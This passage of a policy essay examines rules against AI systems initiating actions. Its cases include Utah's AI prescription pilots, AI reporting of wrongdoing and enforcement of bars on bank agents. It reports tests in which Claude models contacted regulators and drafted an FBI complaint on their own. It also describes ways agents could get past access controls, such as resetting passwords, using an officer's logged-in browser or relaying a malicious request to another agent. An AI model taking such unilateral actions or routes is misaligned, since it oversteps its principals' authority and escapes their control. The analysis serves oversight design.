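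For every 1,000 requests, the system recommended 720 renewals, of which physicians disputed about 65. It held back the other 280, about 87 of them needlessly in the physicians' view. Yesil (2026), in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, reports that agreement rose to 97% after a second review. If that figure applies to the recommended renewals, physicians still disputed about 22 renewals per 1,000 requests.

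A disputed renewal is not necessarily wrong. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides prepared for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with one another. The slides also call the system's excess of caution "good". That judgment is too quick, because a patient whose renewal is on hold may run out of medicine. Doctronic's own proposal attributes $100 billion to $300 billion a year in American health spending to patients not taking their prescribed drugs.

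The figures suggest that the physicians were reading the files, since they initially refused one recommendation in eleven. But the figures don't measure whether patients did better. Yesil points out that agreement measures compliance with a protocol and does not prove that automated refills prevent harm. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, disagreements rated at most "minor-to-moderate risk", and no robust evidence yet of benefits.

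Utah also tightened the pilot's terms. At first, the whole pilot could leave the first phase after 250 prescriptions. Now each group of medicines needs 250 of its own, so a long run of easy renewals for one condition can't advance drugs that the physicians have hardly reviewed. The state dropped two drugs from the list, including flecainide, a heart-rhythm medicine that can itself cause dangerous rhythms. In October 2026, Origo still said physicians approved every renewal.

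### From a bar to staged approval

That same month, Utah let an app from another company, Nolla Health, start prescriptions. The app examines photographs of a patient's face, scores the acne, and picks a treatment from eight creams and gels. It cannot prescribe pills, and it must turn away or refer minors, people who are pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone with severe acne.

The state's rules reduce human control in stages. Two physicians must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the system sends prescriptions directly to the pharmacy and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, physicians check at least 10% of prescriptions once a month, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). The system advances to the next stage only if its choices match the physicians' at least 95% of the time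 and it has not missed any "hard stop", meaning a patient it should have turned away or referred.

These tests are weaker than they sound. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. The hard stops are a bigger concern because few patients trigger them. If ten of the first 100 patients should trigger one, a system that misses a quarter of such patients would still catch all ten about one time in 18. Once sampling starts, a physician has only about a one in ten chance of seeing any particular bad prescription, unless the patient complains.

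Other Utah agreements set stricter tests. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric drugs, must exceed 98% agreement on its first 250 cases and 99% on the next 1,000, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. The system that starts treatments therefore faces an easier test than one that continues them. This makes sense only if the drug matters more than who chose it, which is roughly Utah's view. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, said in KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) that acne was very common and comparatively low in risk. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office becomes less willing to test as the harm from a wrong answer gets worse and harder to undo, though it excludes nothing permanently.

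The general bar on starting prescriptions therefore now applies only to particular systems and drugs. Doctronic's system still may not start prescriptions. Dry facial skin heals in days, and the state can also reverse its decision. A severe adverse event must be reported to regulators within 24 hours, and physicians must then go back to reviewing every prescription before it is issued.

A licensed physician's name appears on every prescription, even when no person wrote it. In its answers to the public, the office promises that the licensing standards for these physicians are "untouched". But under the Doctronic agreement, the state will not discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber of a renewal that the system handled, provided the clinician had no direct contact with the patient or another provider. Patients can still sue. The agreement spares the physician some of the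 blame Elish warned of, but also makes the signature mean less. Nolla's agreement makes the AI's role clearer, because it requires the record to mark a prescription as AI-initiated alongside the physician's identifier, as Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) notes.

Utah's approach may not be typical. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, though the Food and Drug Administration had signalled that it would not intervene. The head of the American Medical Association doubts that such systems can meet his standards. By contrast, a 2025 Nevada law forbids AI systems to provide mental or behavioural care, and limits human providers to using AI for administrative work, with independent review of its output, according to the Kansas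 Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board. A therapist in Nevada apparently may not ask an AI system for a treatment plan even if they would check it themselves, which comes close to a strict bar.

### Reporting wrongdoing

An AI system that reads a company's files or a person's messages may find evidence of a crime. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the January 2026 document on how the company wants its models to behave, says that reporting severe misconduct to an outside party could in principle be compatible with safety, once Claude has exhausted its other options. But in practice it asks Claude to "basically rule out" making such reports without authorisation.

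Anthropic does not want Claude to report to the authorities on its own initiative, because it does not think Claude's judgement is good enough yet, mistakes would do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for receiving such reports. It concedes that Claude may therefore sometimes fall short of what a conscientious human professional would do.

The restriction is narrower than an initiation bar because it rules out only unauthorised reports to outsiders. Claude may tell the people it works for that something looks like fraud, suggest that they call the regulator, and refuse to go on helping. It may also use a reporting channel opened to it by someone with the authority to do so, which is a standing mandate. Since the restriction rests partly on Claude's present judgement and "for now" on society's, Anthropic has left itself room to relax it.

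Earlier tests show why Anthropic was cautious. In 2025 it gave Claude Opus 4 access to email and an instruction to act boldly, then showed it evidence of falsified drug trials. The model wrote to US regulators. The fraud was real within that scenario. In another simulation, run by the company Andon Labs, a Claude model managing a vending business noticed that it was still being charged $2 a day after it had decided to close down, and drafted an urgent complaint to the FBI's cybercrime division. The complaint did not reach the FBI, but a company with thousands of such agents could generate enough reports to take up much of an investigator's time.

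A case in Canada illustrates the argument on the other side. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT user's descriptions of gun violence. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees discussed the account and some wanted to tell the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the user but did not report them, because it saw no credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

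OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting. Under pressure from the Canadian government, it then loosened its criteria for referring users to the police and set up a direct contact with Canadian officers. It also promised to get better at spotting banned users who return, because the attacker had opened a second account. OpenAI said it would have reported the first account under the new criteria. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town.

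Software started the review, and people decided against a report under a threshold that people had written. No report would have been made under a formal bar on machine reporting or under an approval rule either, so the case does not count against such a bar. Only a standing mandate to report automatically might have changed the outcome, and even that is uncertain, because the police already knew the household and had at one time taken guns from it, which they later returned.

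Automatic reporting would also report many people who had done nothing. Suppose ten of a million users are planning violence, and software flags nine of them but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users. That makes about 1,000 wrong flags. Even if reviewers discarded 95% of those and kept every correct one, they would still report about 50 innocent people to the police along with the nine.

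The consequences for those 50 can be serious. In 2022 The New York Times described a father who had photographed his young son's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the picture, a human reviewer agreed, and Google sent a report to the authorities. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account, which held years of email and photographs. Human review didn't protect him because the reviewer saw the image the software had flagged but not the message to the doctor.

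US law requires companies to report the images of child abuse they find, but whether an employee has looked at the images first can affect whether a later police search is lawful. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched a man's email attachments to known illegal images, and the company reported them. An investigator then viewed the files without a warrant. A federal appeals court ruled the search unlawful because no Google employee had opened the files first.

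### Where a proposal does harm by itself

People usually explain reservations like these by pointing to harm that can't be undone, the use of force, or a relationship that depends on trust. The four kinds of action differ on all three.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Does it use or invite force? | Does it depend on trust? | What an AI system may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | No | Yes | Allies and enemies rely on human control | Probably recommend, through a person |
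| Air strike | No | Yes | Little, on the part of those targeted | Propose targets |
| Acne prescription | Mostly | No | Patient and prescriber | Start treatment, under declining review |
| Report to the police | Partly | Yes | User and assistant | Suggest a report, or make one if authorised |

Irreversibility explains much of the pattern. Utah loosened its rule first for creams whose effects fade, and nobody proposes to let software order a nuclear launch. But irreversibility is a better argument for careful approval than for a bar on initiation, because a proposal can be withdrawn until someone approves it. A recommended launch does not happen if the president refuses it, and a prescription that a physician strikes out never reaches the patient.

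A report to the police is different because the police may question the person's employer or search the house before they decide to drop the matter. The report is formally only a proposal, since the police decide whether to act on it, but the father in the Google case was harmed by a report that the authorities turned down. Refusal protects people only if no harm happens before it, so when a request is enough to start an official process, making the request needs its own safeguard.

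An AI assistant's power to report its users could similarly damage trust, even if people rarely acted on its reports. Patients tell therapists things they would tell nobody else, though the law has long made exceptions to confidentiality. Since the *Tarasoff* decision of 1976, California therapists have had a duty to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens. If an assistant might report its users at any moment, they could stop confiding in it, including some it might have talked out of violence.

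Such cases are the strongest case outside finance for an initiation bar, but the choice is still difficult. The father and the families in Tumbler Ridge would want opposite rules, and in both cases a person reviewed what software had flagged and made the decision that went wrong.

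## Whether a rule could establish who initiated an action

A rule against AI systems initiating certain actions would require a way to tell who initiated an action. Sometimes this is clear, as when an officer asks for a closure unprompted, but in many cases it is not. People could judge the unclear cases by at least three criteria: who first named the specific action; who set its target, amount and timing; and whether the person would have considered it without the system.

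### Five borderline cases

A client tells an AI agent to "cut my costs". The agent finds a fund that charges 1.5% a year, or $300 on the client's $20,000 holding, and proposes selling all of it on Monday. The agent named the sale and set all its terms. The client's goal may not have covered the sale. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that an agent can reach the same goal in different ways, and that permission for one does not necessarily cover another. This agent could have looked for cheaper insurance instead. The counterfactual test gives a less clear result, because a client who wanted lower costs might soon have checked the fund's charges anyway.

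Suppose a company treasurer tells an agent in January to watch for spare cash that could go into a particular money-market fund. In June, the agent proposes moving $400,000 on Friday. The treasurer named the action and the target, but the agent chose the amount and the day. The treasurer had considered such a transfer in January but might never have thought of it in June, when the company may need the cash for a tax bill. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, call this kind of problem "authorization decay": permission that was valid when given becomes outdated as the work continues. If an instruction counted as human initiation forever, a bar on AI-initiated actions would hardly restrict agents that run for months.

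Limiting an AI assistant to questions restricts the form of its messages more than their influence. For example, a bank's assistant might ask a compliance officer whether twelve transfers from an account look normal, whether the customer has explained them, and what the bank usually does with such accounts. The officer might reply, "We close them. Do it." The officer named the action, but the assistant picked the account and led the officer to the answer. If the officer had said only "Do it", nobody would have named the action. Zhou and Zhang make a similar point about a source that may answer only yes or no, since a single "yes" can release a confidential document.

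An employee reads an assistant's suggestion to pay a supplier early and enters the request in the payment system as their own. All three tests identify the assistant as the initiator, but the payment record lists the employee.

A benefits agency's software flags a claimant for possible fraud, and an official opens an investigation. The official chose the action and its timing, but the software selected the target. Without the flag, the official would probably never have looked at this claimant.

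| Case | Who first named the action? | Who fixed the terms? | Would the person have considered it anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cut my costs" | Agent | Agent | Perhaps |
| Scheduled agent | Treasurer, in January | Both | Not in June |
| Leading questions | Officer | Mostly the assistant | Probably not |
| Retyped suggestion | Assistant | Assistant | Probably not |
| Flagged claimant | Official | Both | Probably not |

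The counterfactual test addresses the worry about agenda control most directly, but it is too broad. It would count nearly every useful alert as initiation, including the factual message about twelve transfers that a formal bar allows. It is also almost impossible to apply to a single case. A bank could estimate the overall effect of alerts by withholding them from some officers at random. If officers opened 5 of 100 similar cases without an alert and 60 of 100 with one, the alerts would account for about 55 of the 60, but nobody could identify which 55.

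The naming test is simpler, but a system can pass it by asking the right questions. The terms test is the easiest to check because the target, amount and date are usually fields on a form, but different parties often fill in different fields.

### A law about who may raise a subject

Victoria, in Australia, has tried this kind of bar on people. Its Voluntary Assisted Dying Act 2017 lets some terminally ill adults request help to die. Section 8 prohibits health practitioners from initiating a discussion that is "in substance" about assisted dying, or from suggesting it "in substance". They may give information if the patient asks. Willmott describes the section as a safeguard to ensure that the patient's request is voluntary.

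The words "in substance" prevent a doctor from getting around the rule with hints. But the rule also requires doctors to decide whether a patient has raised the subject clearly enough for them to respond. *Barriers to connecting with the voluntary assisted dying system in Victoria, Australia*, which draws on interviews about 28 patients, describes a man with cancer who asked hospital doctors why someone couldn't just give him a needle. They almost laughed it off. He and his family went from doctor to doctor until one understood a later, blunter question and put him in touch with the hospital's coordinator.

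Patients who didn't know that assisted dying was legal could not ask for it, and others might have been waiting for a doctor to mention it. The interviews probably understate this problem, because nearly all the patients had managed to enter the system.

New Zealand has a similar prohibition. In *Health care providers' early experiences of assisted dying in Aotearoa New Zealand*, one participant was reassured that the decision came entirely from the patient, while another called the rule "muzzling". Both reactions make sense, since preventing clinicians from raising assisted dying protects patients from pressure but also keeps the option from someone who might want it.

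Victoria has since decided to relax its bar. From 19 April 2027, doctors, nurses, psychologists and Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander health practitioners may raise assisted dying when discussing end-of-life care, according to the Victorian Department of Health's *Upcoming changes to voluntary assisted dying*. An amendment in the debates of the Parliament of Victoria (2025) keeps the bar for other registered health practitioners. *Voluntary Assisted Dying Amendment Bill 2025* (Aroozoo, Florence and colleagues, 2025) explains that a doctor who raises assisted dying must take reasonable steps to ensure that the patient also knows about treatment and palliative care and their likely outcomes.

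Victoria is replacing its rule about whether the doctor or the patient raises the subject first with one requiring doctors to tell patients the alternatives. A bank could similarly require its system to describe a payment cap whenever it proposes closing an account. The comparison is limited because patients, like investors, decide for themselves, while a compliance officer decides about someone else. Victoria can also discipline doctors for unprofessional conduct if they break the rule, but a bank's software has no professional licence that a regulator could revoke.

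### What a log can prove

Suppose a rule bars a bank's AI system from initiating account closures, and the bank claims that its officers initiated every closure in March. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proposes specifying four things before checking such a claim: which policy applies, which actions and dates the claim covers, which records would settle it and who writes them, and how to decide from those records. The evidence may then support the claim, contradict it or leave it undecidable.

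A good log can show which login submitted each request, what permission it had, which customer the request named and when it arrived. If an agent's own credentials submitted even one closure, the claim is false. It is much harder to show that the claim is true. Zhao proves in a lemma that if two possible histories leave identical records, and the claim is true in only one of them, no reliable rule can decide between them from those records.

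The lemma applies directly to the origin of an idea. An officer might think of closing the account after reading the transfers, or an assistant on the officer's own phone might suggest it. Either way, the officer types the request and the bank's records show the same login, form and time, so the bank cannot tell from them whose idea it was.

Keeping the assistant's conversations would help show who initiated an action when the suggestion was made on the bank's own systems. If the assistant suggested paying $10,417.22 and an employee requested exactly that amount two minutes later, the employee almost certainly copied it. A match on "close the account" proves less, because the officer had only a few options to choose from. Software can also trace where values come from. Zhou and Zhang describe a tool called ToolFence that checks the source of sensitive details in an agent's requests. But such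 tracing fails when a person reads a figure on one screen and types it into another.

An auditor can support a claim about every email an agent sent by comparing the agent's log with that of a mail gateway that all external email must pass through, but no comparable system records all of the officers' ideas.

Digital signatures don't solve this problem. Surapani and colleagues distinguish proof that the holder of a key made a signature from proof that a person understood and intended the resulting action, and conclude that more cryptography cannot supply the second. Many organisations lack even the easier kind of evidence. In a 2026 industry survey they cite, only 28% could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems.

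Who writes the log also matters. In an experiment that Zhao cites, researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in a log kept by an agent's own software. A check of the chain of codes meant to reveal tampering found none of them, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28.

It is also hard to tell who initiated an action when people and agents share a login. In Zhao's invented example, a mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's log lists only three. A person might have used the same account, so nobody can tell who sent the fourth. When a persistent agent acts under a standing mandate, its use of a person's credential does not prove that the person authorised the particular action. *Artificial Id* (2026) therefore recommends recording which agent initiated an action and which part of the user's mandate covered it. For the treasurer's agent, this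 would preserve the January instruction, but someone would still have to decide whether it counted in June.

### Giving the agent no way to submit a request

A bank can avoid some of these disputes by preventing agents from submitting barred requests. It would first give each agent its own identity instead of an employee's login. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes access rules that can distinguish an agent from a user and check what authority each has received. The bank's closure system could then refuse every request from an agent.

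The bank can also keep the necessary credentials away from the agent. In one design that Zhou and Zhang describe, a separate custodian holds them and, much as in ChainIT's protocol, carries out only the operation that the user approved. This design normally enforces an approval rule. The bank could turn it into a bar by having the custodian reject any closure request that an agent drafted, even if an officer approved it. This would work only if the custodian could tell who drafted the request.

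Surapani and colleagues compare six places to put such checks. A check close to the AI model has access to more information about the task, but the agent may bypass it by reaching the tool another way. A check close to the resource is harder to avoid but often has access only to the credential. A bar on submitting closures suits a check close to the resource, because enforcing it requires only knowing who is asking and for what, not judging whether closure is wise.

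The check must cover every route to the action. Wu and colleagues include software updates, maintenance tools and the recovery of lost credentials among the routes to examine. An agent that cannot submit a closure itself can still get around the bar if it can reset an officer's password or if it works in a browser where the officer has already logged in.

An agent might also ask another program to act for it. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent that is only permitted to summarise invoices. It reads a malicious message asking for a payment and passes the request, without the original restriction, to a finance agent. The finance agent has valid credentials, so the payment goes through. Enforcing a bar would require tracing a request through every program that handles it.

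The rule can also lose its meaning when the bank turns it into software. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a policy allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the credential says only that the agent may send mail. The mail service correctly accepts the credential and lets the agent write to Bob. In slightly simplified notation, they require

α(E) ⊆ P,

where E is everything the credentials and checks allow, P is everything the policy allows, and α translates E into the policy's terms. Everything possible in practice must therefore be permitted by the policy.

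An agent without access to the "close account" function might still be able to effectively close a customer's account by setting the payment cap to zero. Zhou and Zhang suggest writing "effect contracts" that list what each tool can change, so that software can compare those effects with the policy. If a contract omitted the cap's effect, the software would miss this workaround, and someone would have to update the contract whenever the tool changed.

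Even a perfect technical barrier would not stop the agent from telling an officer to close the account. To prevent that, the bank could limit its system's messages to fixed fields, such as transfer dates, amounts and address matches. This formal bar would work for software that only sends alerts, but not for an assistant that converses freely, because another program or a person would have to judge whether each message amounted to a suggestion. It also would not affect the assistant on the officer's phone.

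### Copying a suggestion to satisfy the rule

The main weakness of a formal bar is that people may copy a system's suggestion and declare it their own idea, as some investment firms have had their clients do.

Supporters can reply that copying still has value, because an officer who types the customer's name, the action and the reason has to state what the bank is about to do and may notice a mistake. The die-roll experiments offer some indirect support, since people cheated less when they had to state the lie explicitly.

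A hospital trial of a different task provides more direct evidence. Columbia University's *Our Impact* describes how Adelman and colleagues tried to stop clinicians from placing orders for the wrong patient. They randomly assigned clinicians to three groups. One worked as usual. Another saw the patient's name, gender and age and had to click once to confirm them. The third had to enter the patient's initials, gender and age before the order screen would open.

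The single click reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16%, and re-entering the details reduced them by 41%. The researchers counted orders that a clinician cancelled within ten minutes and then placed for another patient within the next ten, so they missed mistakes that nobody noticed. In interviews, clinicians confirmed that 76% of the events counted this way were real near misses.

By this measure, an earlier count at a large medical centre found 58 wrong-patient orders per 100,000. If re-entry cut that rate by 41%, it would prevent about 24 of them, or one for every 4,200 orders. A hospital might accept the extra work because typing three details is quick and the wrong drug can kill. A bank closes far fewer accounts than a hospital places orders, so it could ask its officers to do more for each one.

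The trial supports only part of the reply. Re-entry made clinicians check whether they had the right patient, not whether the drug was a good choice. Retyping a customer's name may likewise keep an officer from closing the wrong account without making the officer reconsider whether to close an account at all. For that, the officer would have to write something that bears on the decision, such as why a payment cap would not be enough. Even then, an assistant could write the reason for the officer to copy.

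The benefit also doesn't depend on who initiated the action. An approval rule can require officers to re-enter the details of a system's proposal before they approve it. A better display may sometimes help too, without any typing. According to *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, another study found that putting the patient's photograph on the order screen appeared to reduce the same kind of error.

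### Which versions of the rule would work

A rule is easier to enforce if it concerns the submission of a request and not the origin of an idea:

| Version of the rule | What someone must establish | Would it work? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent may not submit certain formal requests | Who or what submitted the request | Yes, if agents cannot use people's logins |
| The organisation's alerts may contain only listed facts | What its software sent | Yes, for fixed alerts, though facts and scores can still steer people |
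| No AI system may suggest the action, even indirectly | What each message implied | Not for open conversation |
| The idea must come from a person | What the person was thinking, and why | No |
| The person would have considered the action anyway | What would have happened without the system | No, and it would forbid useful alerts |

The narrowest workable rule is the one in the first row. It would apply to a short list of formal steps, such as opening a closure case or filing a police report. The receiving system would reject any request that came from an agent, directly or through another program. A person would have to enter the target and terms under a login that agents cannot use. The organisation would also keep a record of whatever its own AI system had told that person.

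This is narrower than a full formal bar because an assistant could still recommend the action in conversation. In all five borderline cases, the system could still do everything it did before submission, but a person would have to enter the request, so nobody would need to decide whose idea it was. A bank could support the claim that its officers had submitted every closure in March, but not that they had thought of every closure.

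A fingerprint check at submission would stop an agent from submitting a request alone, but the agent might still fill in the form in the officer's browser and leave only the fingerprint to the officer. The officer would then be approving the agent's proposal, so the rule would require human approval without barring agents from initiating closures. To prevent this, the bank would have to keep agents off the device or page where officers submit closures.

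For account closures, the surviving rule achieves little more than an approval rule that makes officers type the details, but it achieves more for reports to the police, because a submission can do harm before anyone can refuse it.
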